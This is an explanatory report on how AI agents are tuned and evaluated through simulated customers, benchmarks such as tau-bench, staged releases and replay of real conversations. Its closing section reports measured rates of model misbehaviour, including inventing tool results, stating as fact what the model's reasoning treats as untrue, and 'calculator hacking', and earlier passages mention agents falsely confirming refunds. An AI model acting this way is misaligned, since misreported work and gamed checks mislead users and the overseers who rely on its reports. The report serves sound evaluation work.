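# How AI agents are tuned through simulated tests, staged release and user feedback

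## What is tuned in an agent, and the three kinds of evidence

An AI agent consists of a language model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps, and the software and instructions around it. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and carry out office work. Developers seldom get an agent's behavior right by planning alone. They test a version on simulated users, release it to a few real ones, look at what those people did and complained about, change something, and repeat the process. This section explains what developers can adjust and how they find out whether an adjustment helped.

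*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. When a frustrated customer writes in, the agent has to verify the customer's identity, check the refund policy, refund no more than a set limit, send a confirmation and close the ticket, all within ten turns. Two agents could both do this and still be very different to deal with.

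### The settings

Agents differ in when they ask and when they act. If a customer writes that their shoes don't fit, the agent can start a refund or ask whether a larger size would do. *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers from OpenAI, says that the GPT-6 Astra model asks more often than its predecessors when the answer could change the result, so it may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The guide supplies wording that encourages the model to proceed without asking.

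What the agent may do without approval is a separate matter. OpenAI suggests letting the model do read-only and reversible work on its own, then bring a person the finished result for approval. Our refund agent would look up the order, calculate the refund and draft the confirmation, and wait for approval only before sending the money.

Developers also set how much the agent says and how long it thinks. Longer thinking generally gives better answers, but it costs more and makes the customer wait longer. OpenAI now lets developers change the thinking effort during a conversation, so the agent could answer a question about a delivery date quickly and think longer about a disputed charge.

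Developers also tune when an agent hands a conversation over to a person. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the support agents of the digital bank Nubank, which pass a conversation to staff when the request falls outside their written routines, when they cannot fetch the data they need, or when they have low confidence in their answer. This setting can make reported ratings misleading, because an agent that hands over every hard case and every angry customer will get better ratings on the easy ones it keeps, while resolving a smaller share of problems alone.

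### Where the settings live

An agent's general tendencies, such as wordiness or a habit of asking, come largely from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Changing them takes more training, and a company that uses a large developer's model mostly has to accept the weights as they are. The system prompt, the standing text that the model receives with every conversation, can be edited in minutes. Tool descriptions are also text, and cover what each tool does, what inputs it needs and when not to use it. Gupta and colleagues treat them as part of the prompt, because a vague description leads the model to call a tool at the wrong time or with the wrong inputs. The surrounding software is ordinary code that determines which tools exist, what limits apply, how much thinking the model does by default and where a handover goes.

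Many settings could go in more than one of these places, and the choice affects how reliably the agent follows them. If a refund limit appears only in the system prompt, the agent will probably respect it most of the time. If the payment software rejects any larger sum, no customer can persuade the agent to exceed it. Nubank's engineers similarly put fixed sequences in code, wrapping two lookups into one tool so that the model cannot make them in the wrong order. They also make every tool that takes an action safe to call twice, since models sometimes retry after an error. Otherwise, a brief network fault could lead the agent to refund a customer twice.

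A setting can be changed quickly, but it can take days or weeks to learn that the change was a mistake. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives two examples from the company's coding agent. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the agent's default thinking effort from high to medium, and on April 7 it reversed the decision. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages, and on April 20 it removed the line. Both edits were small, and nearly all the time before each reversal went into finding out what the edit had done.

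### Transcript, outcome and the kinds of evidence

Engineers call the version now serving users the incumbent and its possible replacement the candidate. Each term covers the model and everything around it, because a test of an agent measures the whole system.

A test starts from a task with defined inputs and a definition of success. Each attempt at the task is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, with its messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. The outcome is the state of affairs when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Similarly, an agent may apologize warmly and confirm a refund that isn't in the payments table. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the transcript or the outcome.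 A program can reliably check the payments table, but a model or a person is needed to judge whether the agent was patient with an angry customer.

Offline evaluation means any test run without real users. For a support agent, it usually involves a simulated user, a second language model that plays the customer. Live use, which engineers call production, is the agent's work with real people. It produces records such as completed refunds and handovers to staff. User feedback is what those people say about the agent in ratings and complaints, and what their behaviour suggests about it.

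| | Simulation | Live use | User feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at the start, low for each further run | Measuring equipment and enough traffic | Low to collect, high to read and sort |
| Speed | Fast enough to repeat after every change | Days or weeks for a sound comparison | Irregular |
| Realism | Depends on how well the developer imagined the users | Full | Full, but from the minority who respond |
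| Who suffers from a failure | Nobody outside the company | Customers, often before the developer knows | Customers who have already met the problem |

The Claude Code episode is a good reason to doubt that developers should rely almost entirely on simulation, even though the table shows that it is quick and harms no one. Before lowering the thinking effort, Anthropic tested the change and found that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent work with much shorter waits on most tasks. That measurement may well have been correct, but the tests could not establish whether programmers would prefer better work or shorter waits, and the programmers who wrote in wanted the slower, more intelligent agent.

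Records of live use would not have settled the question either. Anthropic added notices and a visible selector to remind people that they could raise the effort, but most stayed on medium. Someone who saw only this behaviour could have concluded that they were content. Complaints showed otherwise, but Anthropic at first had trouble separating the reports of worse work, which had been coming in since early March, from the usual variation in feedback. Three changes, one of them a bug that discarded the agent's earlier reasoning, were reaching different groups of users on different dates, so their combined effect looked like a vague general decline.

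The line about message length had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after it ran a broader set, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. Offline evaluation could have caught the fault, but the company had not run the right test before release. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the repairs possible. The complaints gave it a reason to investigate, and controlled tests let it trace part of the problem to a particular line.

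### The fast cycle and the slow cycle

Gupta and colleagues organise this work as two nested loops. The fast loop runs offline. For example, if the refund agent skips the identity check in some simulated conversations, a developer reads the failed transcripts, traces the omission to a step in the written routine, edits that step and runs the tests again. No customer is affected if the first few edits fail.

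A candidate that matches or beats the current version offline then enters the slow loop. Nubank releases it to between 1% and 5% of traffic and monitors customer satisfaction, the share of problems resolved without staff, handovers and errors. The slow loop can reveal problems that nobody had written a test for. For example, one group of customers may be consistently less satisfied than the rest, or handovers may rise for a newly launched product. Rewording a sentence often won't fix these problems, so the team may have to write a new routine or redesign a tool.

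The fast loop depends on the slow one for test cases. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and to keep turning the problems users report into new tests. A team that doesn't do this can keep improving its test scores while fitting the agent to simulated customers rather than real ones.

### Where the method comes from

Designers of computer systems argued for this kind of cycle long before language models. In *Designing for usability*, Gould and Lewis (1985) set out three principles: attending to users early and continually, measuring how people actually use the system, and repeatedly modifying and retesting it, whether it is a simulation, a prototype or the real system. They argued against trying to get a design right the first time. Their advice was not common practice. When researchers asked 450 designers and developers to list the steps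 they would recommend, 26% mentioned none of the three principles and another 35% mentioned only one. Cockton (2008) judged that the principles still underpinned the field's standards more than two decades later.

Gould, Boies and colleagues (1987), in *The 1984 Olympic Message System*, tried the principles on a voice-mail service for about 10,000 athletes and officials at the Los Angeles games. They began with printed scripts of imagined calls. They then ran a simulation in which people pressed keys on a computer terminal while an experimenter read the prompts aloud and typed in their spoken messages. After many rounds, the designers thought the interface was excellent. They then installed it at a sporting event with competitors from 65 countries, and within five days they had a list of 57 usability items to deal with. The sign-on sequence, for instance, had been tested in several rounds,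 but only with English speakers. More rounds with the same kind of participant would hardly have helped, because the team needed to test with people it had not thought to invite. Developers whose simulated customers all resemble one another have the same problem.

*Iterative user-interface design* (Nielsen, 1993) reported a median usability improvement of 38% per iteration across four case studies, and 165% from the first version to the last. *The Value of Iterative Design* (Bailey, 2005) describes a controlled study, published in 1993, in which programmers revised their own systems over three or four rounds. Task completion rose by 16% and task times improved by 26%. The measures differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but 38% shouldn't be treated as a fixed rate of improvement. Testing with people was also expensive. Nielsen put the cost of one research project on iterative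 design, with 99 test subjects, at $62,786. That expense helps explain the appeal of using a language model to simulate customers, which can be done at any hour.

OpenAI applies a similar idea to the release of whole models, under the name iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI advances through a series of increasingly useful systems, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one in real use, while society has time to adapt. The company did the opposite with its early model GPT-2, which it initially withheld for fear of misuse. An obvious objection to iterative deployment is that it exposes the public to risks the company does not yet understand. OpenAI partly accepts this objection, acknowledging that some future models may carry unacceptable risks and saying it may then confine a model to restricted settings or trusted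 users.

### What is different about agents

The athletes' voice-mail system gave the same response whenever a caller pressed the same keys. An agent may complete a refund on Monday and fail on an identical request on Tuesday, so a single trial proves little. If trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *k* trials succeed is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time therefore has a 42% chance of succeeding in all of three trials and a 98% chance of succeeding in at least one. One success may be enough for a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but a shop needs the agent to succeed in every trial because its customers expect the refund to work every time.

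The effects of an edit are also harder to confine in an agent. When Gould's team added the words "three-letter Olympic" to a confusing prompt, it had to make the same change in the help messages, the printed guide and the translations, but it could list every place the words would appear. Anthropic's line about message length was meant to shorten what the agent wrote, but it made the agent's code worse. A single line can also improve an agent. When Gupta and colleagues moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it stopped looking up a customer's details before replying. The older model had inferred that step, while the newer one needed an explicit instruction. Adding one restored the lookup.

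Developers disagree about how much retesting this calls for. The Nubank team versions the parts of its prompt separately and holds that a change to one step of a routine does not require testing the whole. Anthropic concluded the opposite from its experience in the spring, and committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. They differ partly because of what they were editing, since a step in a card-delivery routine affects fewer conversations than a rule about every message. But the model processes the assembled prompt as a whole, so one passage can affect how the model acts on another even when the two are kept in separate files. Anthropic's rule looks safer for anything that applies across all conversations.

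## Testing an agent on simulated users and tools

A team that reruns its tests after every edit to a prompt needs hundreds of conversations each time, far more than it could arrange with real customers. A second language model therefore plays the customer, and the agent's tools work on invented records. Nubank has built a simulator of its own customers. The best-known public example is τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, according to *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which used τ-bench to test how well simulated customers substitute for real people.

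### One test from start to finish

In one shop task, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from an order he has received. He wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple's system. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. The scenario is useful because a hasty agent can get it wrong, perhaps by choosing a keyboard without a backlight. Other scenarios test whether the agent can refuse. In one airline task, the customer demands a refund five times and then gives up without cancelling, and the agent has to follow the airline's policy throughout.

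The developer then writes instructions for the simulated customer, giving a goal, some facts and usually a manner of speaking. Rossi, for example, is "detail-oriented" and wants everything handled in one go. The agent never sees these instructions, so it has to ask for Rossi's order number, and it will learn his second choice only if it tells him that the keyboard he wants is out of stock. Some instructions also include a change of mind. Steel's *tau bench*, a page on a leaderboard site, quotes a task in which a shy customer asks to return a charger and then, before confirming, decides to return a bookshelf and a cycling helmet too, so an agent that processes the first request before the customer confirms will fail.

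*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts what the customer wants and knows in one block of the prompt and how the customer writes in another. A developer can then make Rossi curt or chatty without accidentally changing what he wants.

After each reply from the agent, the simulating model reads its instructions and the conversation so far, then writes the customer's next message. The customer supplies a postcode if the agent asks for one, and should object if the agent offers the wrong keyboard, though the model may miss the mistake. Because the conversation isn't scripted, two trials of the same task can go quite differently.

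When the agent looks up an order, τ-bench runs ordinary code on a small database of invented customers, products and orders. An exchange changes the database, so the next lookup shows the new state, and every trial starts from a fresh copy. For tools that are hard to copy this way, such as another company's booking system, a developer can have a language model invent the results from a description of the tool. The same method can be used to replay recorded coding sessions. It is quick to set up, but the invented results have to agree with one another. If an order costs $120 at the first lookup and $95 at the second, the agent may refund the wrong amount because of an error in the simulation. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping a written record of the invented orders and payments and giving it to the model with every call.

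τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, gives the customer tools as well. In its telecom tasks, for instance, the agent may have to talk a customer through changing a setting on a phone that only the customer can touch. The simulated customer changes the setting with a tool call of its own and reports what the phone now shows. Because the phone has a recorded state, the simulating model has less room to make up an answer.

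The test ends when the model simulating the customer writes a stop marker, which it should do once the customer has what they wanted or has no reason to continue. Developers also set a maximum length, because two language models can keep exchanging polite messages for a long time. A program then compares the final database with the one correct end state and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer asked for.

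This check is reliable only if the task and its expected result are correct. Later audits found faults in some τ-bench tasks and their expected results, and Princeton's page for τ-bench (airline, clean) now lists agents' scores on a curated subset of the original 50 airline tasks.

### Why one trial isn't enough

τ-bench made prominent a measure called pass^k, the chance that all *k* trials of a task succeed. Engineers write pass@k for the chance that at least one does. For an agent with a 75% success rate, pass^3 is about 42% and pass@3 about 98%.

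In practice nobody knows the agent's true pass rate, which is 75% in this example, so pass^k has to be estimated from trials. If an agent passes *c* out of *n* trials of a task, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain only passes. This equals C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. With six passes in eight trials, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only passes, which gives 36%. This is below the true 42% because eight trials are a small sample, but the estimate is right on average and the errors largely cancel over many tasks.

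An average over many tasks can also hide whether an agent is erratic or consistently fails certain tasks. One agent might have a 75% chance of passing each task, while another always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest. Both average 75% on single trials, but the first agent's pass^3 is 42%, while the second's pass^3 and pass@3 are both 75%. The first agent's developer might make it more consistent by moving some steps out of the prompt and into code. The second agent lacks some ability or instruction, so running it again won't help.

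Real agents fall between these extremes. CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, lists results for several models from early 2026. GPT-5.2 passed 68% of single trials, and its pass^3 was 53%. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have passed three times in a row only 31% of the time, so many of its failures must have been on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly lower on single trials, at 67%, but higher on three in a row, at 58%, so it would probably be the better choice for a shop.

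Scores from different companies are harder to compare. Steel warns that each company chooses its own prompt, tool descriptions and number of trials. Seshadri and colleagues showed that scores also depend on which model plays the customer.

### Simulated customers compared with people

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two tests could easily mistake that nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

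They then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They divided the Americans by dialect and age, which made nine groups, most with about 40 members. Each person acted out four tasks from a pool of 18. The researchers had removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that people would write as they normally do.

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between the dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They had recruited white speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so other differences between the groups may also have contributed. A developer who tested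 only on the standard simulated customer would have missed the gap. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the United States act out all 165 τ-bench tasks with an agent built on GPT-5.2, and tried 31 simulators on the same tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable one.

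The transcripts suggest why. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%. When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, a person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and agreed to add bags to the wrong reservation.

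| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nine groups in four countries | 451 in the United States |
| Tasks | 18 from the shop | 165 from the shop and the airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulators | 50% | Up to 77.8% |

Both studies found that simulation inflated success on average, though Seshadri and colleagues found a smaller effect than Zhou, Sun and colleagues did. Seshadri and colleagues chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from 0% to 100% success with a simulated customer, so the simulated average was 50% by design. Success averaged 45.2% with American participants and between 43.5% and 46.2% with those in the other three countries. Simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. It hardly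 inflated average success at all for speakers of Standard American English.

The finding about hard tasks is weaker. The agent never succeeded on the hardest tasks with a simulated customer, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. Seshadri and colleagues had picked those tasks because the agent failed all five simulated runs, and they used the same runs as the simulator's score. An agent that passes a task 30% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about 17% of the time. The agent therefore probably failed some of the hardest tasks by chance and would have done better in new simulated runs too. The same selection makes the easiest tasks look easier than they are.

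Zhou, Sun and colleagues partly avoided this by defining difficulty as the average over all their simulators. They also compared separate groups of people as a baseline. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and human success rates was 9.6 points when GPT-4o played the customer, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. GPT-4o therefore predicted outcomes nearly as well as another group of people would have, even though its writing was very different from theirs.

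Neither study tested agents with real customers, who have something at stake. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the customer for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of these people may have forgotten a line of their instructions, whereas a real customer seldom forgets what they meant to buy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues discarded conversations in which a person had played the part badly, which probably raised the agents' success rate with people. An agent's success rate with a shop's real customers could be higher or lower than either study's figure.

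The people in the larger study often disagreed with the program that scored their conversations. When the program marked a conversation as a failure, they considered it a success 70.6% of the time. When it marked one as a success, they considered it a failure or only a partial success 33% of the time. The program may still be right, since a customer can't see whether the agent changed the right row in the database. But a developer who tunes an agent on this score alone may not make customers any happier.

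### Attempts at repair

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini behave more like a human user by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, it improved in two ways, becoming less polite and giving away less at the start. But it also expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and the gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

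When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulator only to use fewer polite phrases, 11 of their 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. The simulator then predicted results better for Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worse for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai improved the match with Indian participants, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi worsened the match with Kenyans.

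Scripted moods also cause problems, because models exaggerate them to different degrees. When told that the customer was extremely distraught, Llama 3 wrote stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. Zhu and colleagues removed mood instructions from τ-bench's shop tasks, and the agent's success rate rose with all six simulating models they tried, by as much as 16.7 points, which showed that part of the benchmark's difficulty had come from exaggerated emotion.

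They replaced the scripted moods with habits taken from real people. From a public collection of conversations with chatbots, they extracted 7,275 profiles, each a list of instructions with examples in the user's own words. A profile might include an instruction to write "hmm" when hesitating, with two messages in which the person did so. The examples show the simulating model how strongly to express each habit. A language model compared simulated conversations with the originals on five aspects and judged whether they matched. The match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%.

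That average includes technical knowledge, one of the five aspects, where simulators matched people 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four, the average rose from about 7% without a profile to 33% with one, so two thirds of the comparisons still didn't match. The profiles also come from people who were talking to a chatbot, most of them young and well educated, and they may write differently when they want a refund.

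With these profiles, the agent's success rate fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 points on shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues see this as a more realistic test, but the change on shop tasks ranged from a 15.5-point drop to a 5.7-point gain, depending on which model simulated the user. They also had no human success rates to compare these results with.

Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, made that comparison in October. They used 483 human conversations from the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in which the agent succeeded 61% of the time, and measured how far the agent's success rate with each kind of simulator was from that figure. They also tested their own method, CUE, which learns people's habits from many conversations and turns them into written instructions for the simulating model. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

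| Simulating model | No persona | RealUserSim profile | CUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

No method was best throughout, and with Llama both kinds of persona made the prediction worse. Kantharuban and Mueller point out that a persona can make a simulated customer more lifelike while also changing how difficult the task is. RealUserSim's prompt gives writing style the highest priority, and Zhu and colleagues noticed that style often took precedence over the task. A weak model imitating a customer who skips capital letters may also leave out the order number.

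Another approach is to train a model specifically to write like a user. UserLM, one such model, did well on measures of how human its messages looked, but the agent's success rate with it differed by 39 points from the rate with people. It sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested four specialized models, including UserLM, and the agent succeeded less often with all of them than with people. They attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realism. All four are small, so a larger model trained the same way might do better.

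Other groups are collecting better material for simulating users. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu and colleagues) builds simulated customers from what a business knows about its customers, such as profiles of its ideal ones. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) presents a new set of conversations between people and AI, collected to measure how much simulated users differ from real ones.

A developer still has to decide which simulator to trust, and the published measures of realism are an uncertain guide. In November, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work or pursuing the wrong goal, and checked whether four existing sets of measures detected them. No set detected more than six of the ten. All four missed a user that favored one particular agent, which is about the worst fault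 when a developer is comparing two versions.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then proposed measures that caught all ten faults, although they had chosen the faults themselves, which made this easier. They applied the measures to six simulators, using 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The simulator whose ranking of the agents came closest to the reference ranking was not the one that behaved most like the original users. A team that only wants to know which of two agents is better may therefore do well with a simulator that doesn't behave much like real users.

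### When a new agent brings a different customer

In *The Illusion of Intervention*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that a simulated customer's errors may not cancel when a developer compares two agents, because a change in the agent can also change who the simulated customer is. If the customer stayed the same and was too easygoing with both agents, subtracting one result from the other should remove most of the error, making the comparison safer than an estimate of a success rate.

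They give the example of two health coaches that each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man, one discussing exercise in technical terms and the other more generally. The instructions leave out how fit the man is, so the simulating model fills that in from everything it has read so far, including the coach's messages. He may become a serious athlete when talking to the technical coach and someone who rarely exercises when talking to the other. If he is happier with one coach, the developer can't tell whether that coach is better or just talked to a man who was easier to please.

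Let *A* be the agent, *Y* the customer's satisfaction and *x* the traits that the instructions leave out. The average satisfaction that a simulation measures is

*E*[*Y* | *A*] = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *E*[*Y* | *A*, *x*] · *P*(*x* | *A*)

In an experiment that randomly assigns real people to agents, the mix of users, *P*(*x* | *A*), is the same for both agents, because the assignment doesn't change what kind of person someone is. In a simulation, the mix can differ. Suppose that easygoing customers are satisfied 90% of the time and demanding ones 50%, whichever agent they get. If the simulating model plays an easygoing customer in 70% of conversations in response to the first agent's style, but only 40% in response to the second's, measured satisfaction will be 78% for the first agent and 66% for the second. The first will appear 12 percentage points better, though the two are equally good.

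To detect the problem, Lin and colleagues had simulated users talk with an agent that either praised or disparaged a book or film. They then asked the users about their race, citizenship and politics, which no agent could have changed. If the same people had been in both conversations, the answers should have had the same distribution. With several of the models tested, the answers differed substantially between the two versions of the agent. The two smallest and oldest models showed very little difference in the film test, perhaps because they are worse at inferring what a person is like from context.

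Their remedy is to specify more about each simulated customer in advance. They ask the simulated users for further details after both versions of the conversation, choose one set of answers at random for each user, add it to that user's description and run the experiment again. Details closely related to the task usually made the two populations more similar. General details such as income and education sometimes made them less similar at first, which is a problem because developers usually put those details in a persona. With one model, GPT-OSS, the method made little difference.

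Praise and disparagement are a much bigger change than most edits to a support agent. A customer like Yusuf Rossi also has a fixed order and a fixed goal, so the model has less to fill in. But his instructions don't specify how patient he is or how much he knows about thermostats, and a warmer agent could well make the simulated Rossi more patient. The risk is greatest when a developer changes the agent's manner and then asks the simulated customer how satisfied it was. The risk is smaller when a program checks the database, although a more patient customer still gives the agent more chances to complete the task.

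### What an imperfect simulator is good for

A simulator can reveal a failure even if it can't predict how often the failure will happen. Zhu and colleagues describe a simulated airline customer who wanted to cancel two reservations. In plain simulation, the customer named both, and the agent cancelled them. With a terse profile, the customer only told the agent to go ahead with the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. The developer can fix this without knowing how many real customers write like that, by making the agent list the reservations and wait for the customer to confirm.

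However, someone has to read the transcript before changing the agent. In another failed test, the model simulating a hesitant customer agreed to a cancellation that the scenario had told it to refuse. A developer who changed the agent to pass that test would have been tuning it to the simulating model's mistake.

Simulation can also find large differences between agents. *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas* describes a test of two designs for a sales adviser, one that kept track of the state of the conversation and one that didn't. Their success rates with simulated customers differed by about 37 points, and a simulator is very unlikely to produce a gap that large between equally good agents. Small differences are harder to trust. If two agents each succeed about 65% of the time and attempt each of 165 tasks once, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to ten points between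 them. More trials reduce that margin but don't correct the simulator's biases. A team that finds a three-point improvement should at least repeat the test with a different model simulating the customer to see whether the improvement persists.

Simulators are worst at predicting absolute rates. One simulator in a study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave a rate of 77.8%, which would have been a poor forecast even for people acting out the same tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds. If it doesn't, the team can compare the human and simulated transcripts of the same task to look for where the two customers began to act differently.

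## Replaying real conversations through a new version before release

A company whose agent already has users can test a new version on real conversations instead of inventing customers. It takes a conversation from its records, deletes the old version's reply and has the new version write one. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT under the name Deployment Simulation, mainly to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, explains the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

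### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose a shop wants to know how often a new refund agent will falsely tell customers that it has sent their money. The developer first draws a random sample of recent customer messages, so that common requests appear as often as they do in live use. The developer then cuts each conversation after the sampled message, removing the current agent's reply and everything that followed. The new agent writes the next reply, using the instructions and tools it would have in live use, as far as the developer can reproduce them.

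The fourth step is to audit the new replies and count the misbehavior in them. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking, and the developer adds any it finds to the list. A language model then grades every reply using a fixed instruction for each item on the list. If the model finds 30 false refund claims in 100,000 replies, the developer forecasts the same rate in live use.

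After release, the developer repeats the count on the candidate's real conversations. The grading instructions have to stay the same, because otherwise a rise could come from the change in instructions rather than from the agent. This step shows the developer how far to trust the next forecast.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each forecast replays the previous version's conversations, so the four releases gave three forecasts to check. The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecast without knowing the results and the other two in retrospect. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. They also left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached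 files, so the results describe ordinary chat better than agents.

### How the forecasts compared with live use

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern what the model writes to the user, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty about its own work, such as inventing the results of a tool call.

They compared the replay with a test that OpenAI already used in release decisions, a set of difficult prompts from live use that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

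Part of that gap arose because the difficult prompts about extremism produced no failures with any of the models. They therefore couldn't indicate a direction of change, and the researchers counted all three extremism comparisons as misses. Without those three comparisons, the replay was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine, little better than chance.

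Across all 60 forecasts (20 categories and three releases), the forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehavior are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate strongly with the live rates. Repeating the previous version's rates would probably also give a strong correlation.

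Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the replay would predict how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved more accurately than the simple assumption that it would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The results didn't support the hypothesis. The replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The score works as follows. If a category has *K* cases among *N* live replies, a forecast rate *p* receives a loss of

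−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The loss is lower when the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. An error on a common misbehavior raises the loss more than the same proportional error on a rare one, so a few common categories largely determined the result. The table shows some of the rates, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
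|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay forecast for invented tool results was very accurate, while assuming no change would have missed a threefold rise. But the replay predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, which instead became more common. These two categories nearly cancelled out in the average, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

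The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the model's release. After the release, they improved their software and registered revised forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the results. They later corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate that had favored their own method. Neither set of forecasts reliably beat the assumption of no change, with or without the correction.

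Assuming no change is still of little use to a developer, because it can never justify delaying a release. Williams and colleagues point out that the replay was more accurate than this assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, they could identify those categories only afterwards, and the assumption is necessarily wrong by at least that factor in all of them.

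Before a release, a developer needs to know how often forecasts of large changes come true. In the replay for GPT-5.4, the predicted rate differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. After release, the live rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them and in the opposite direction in three.

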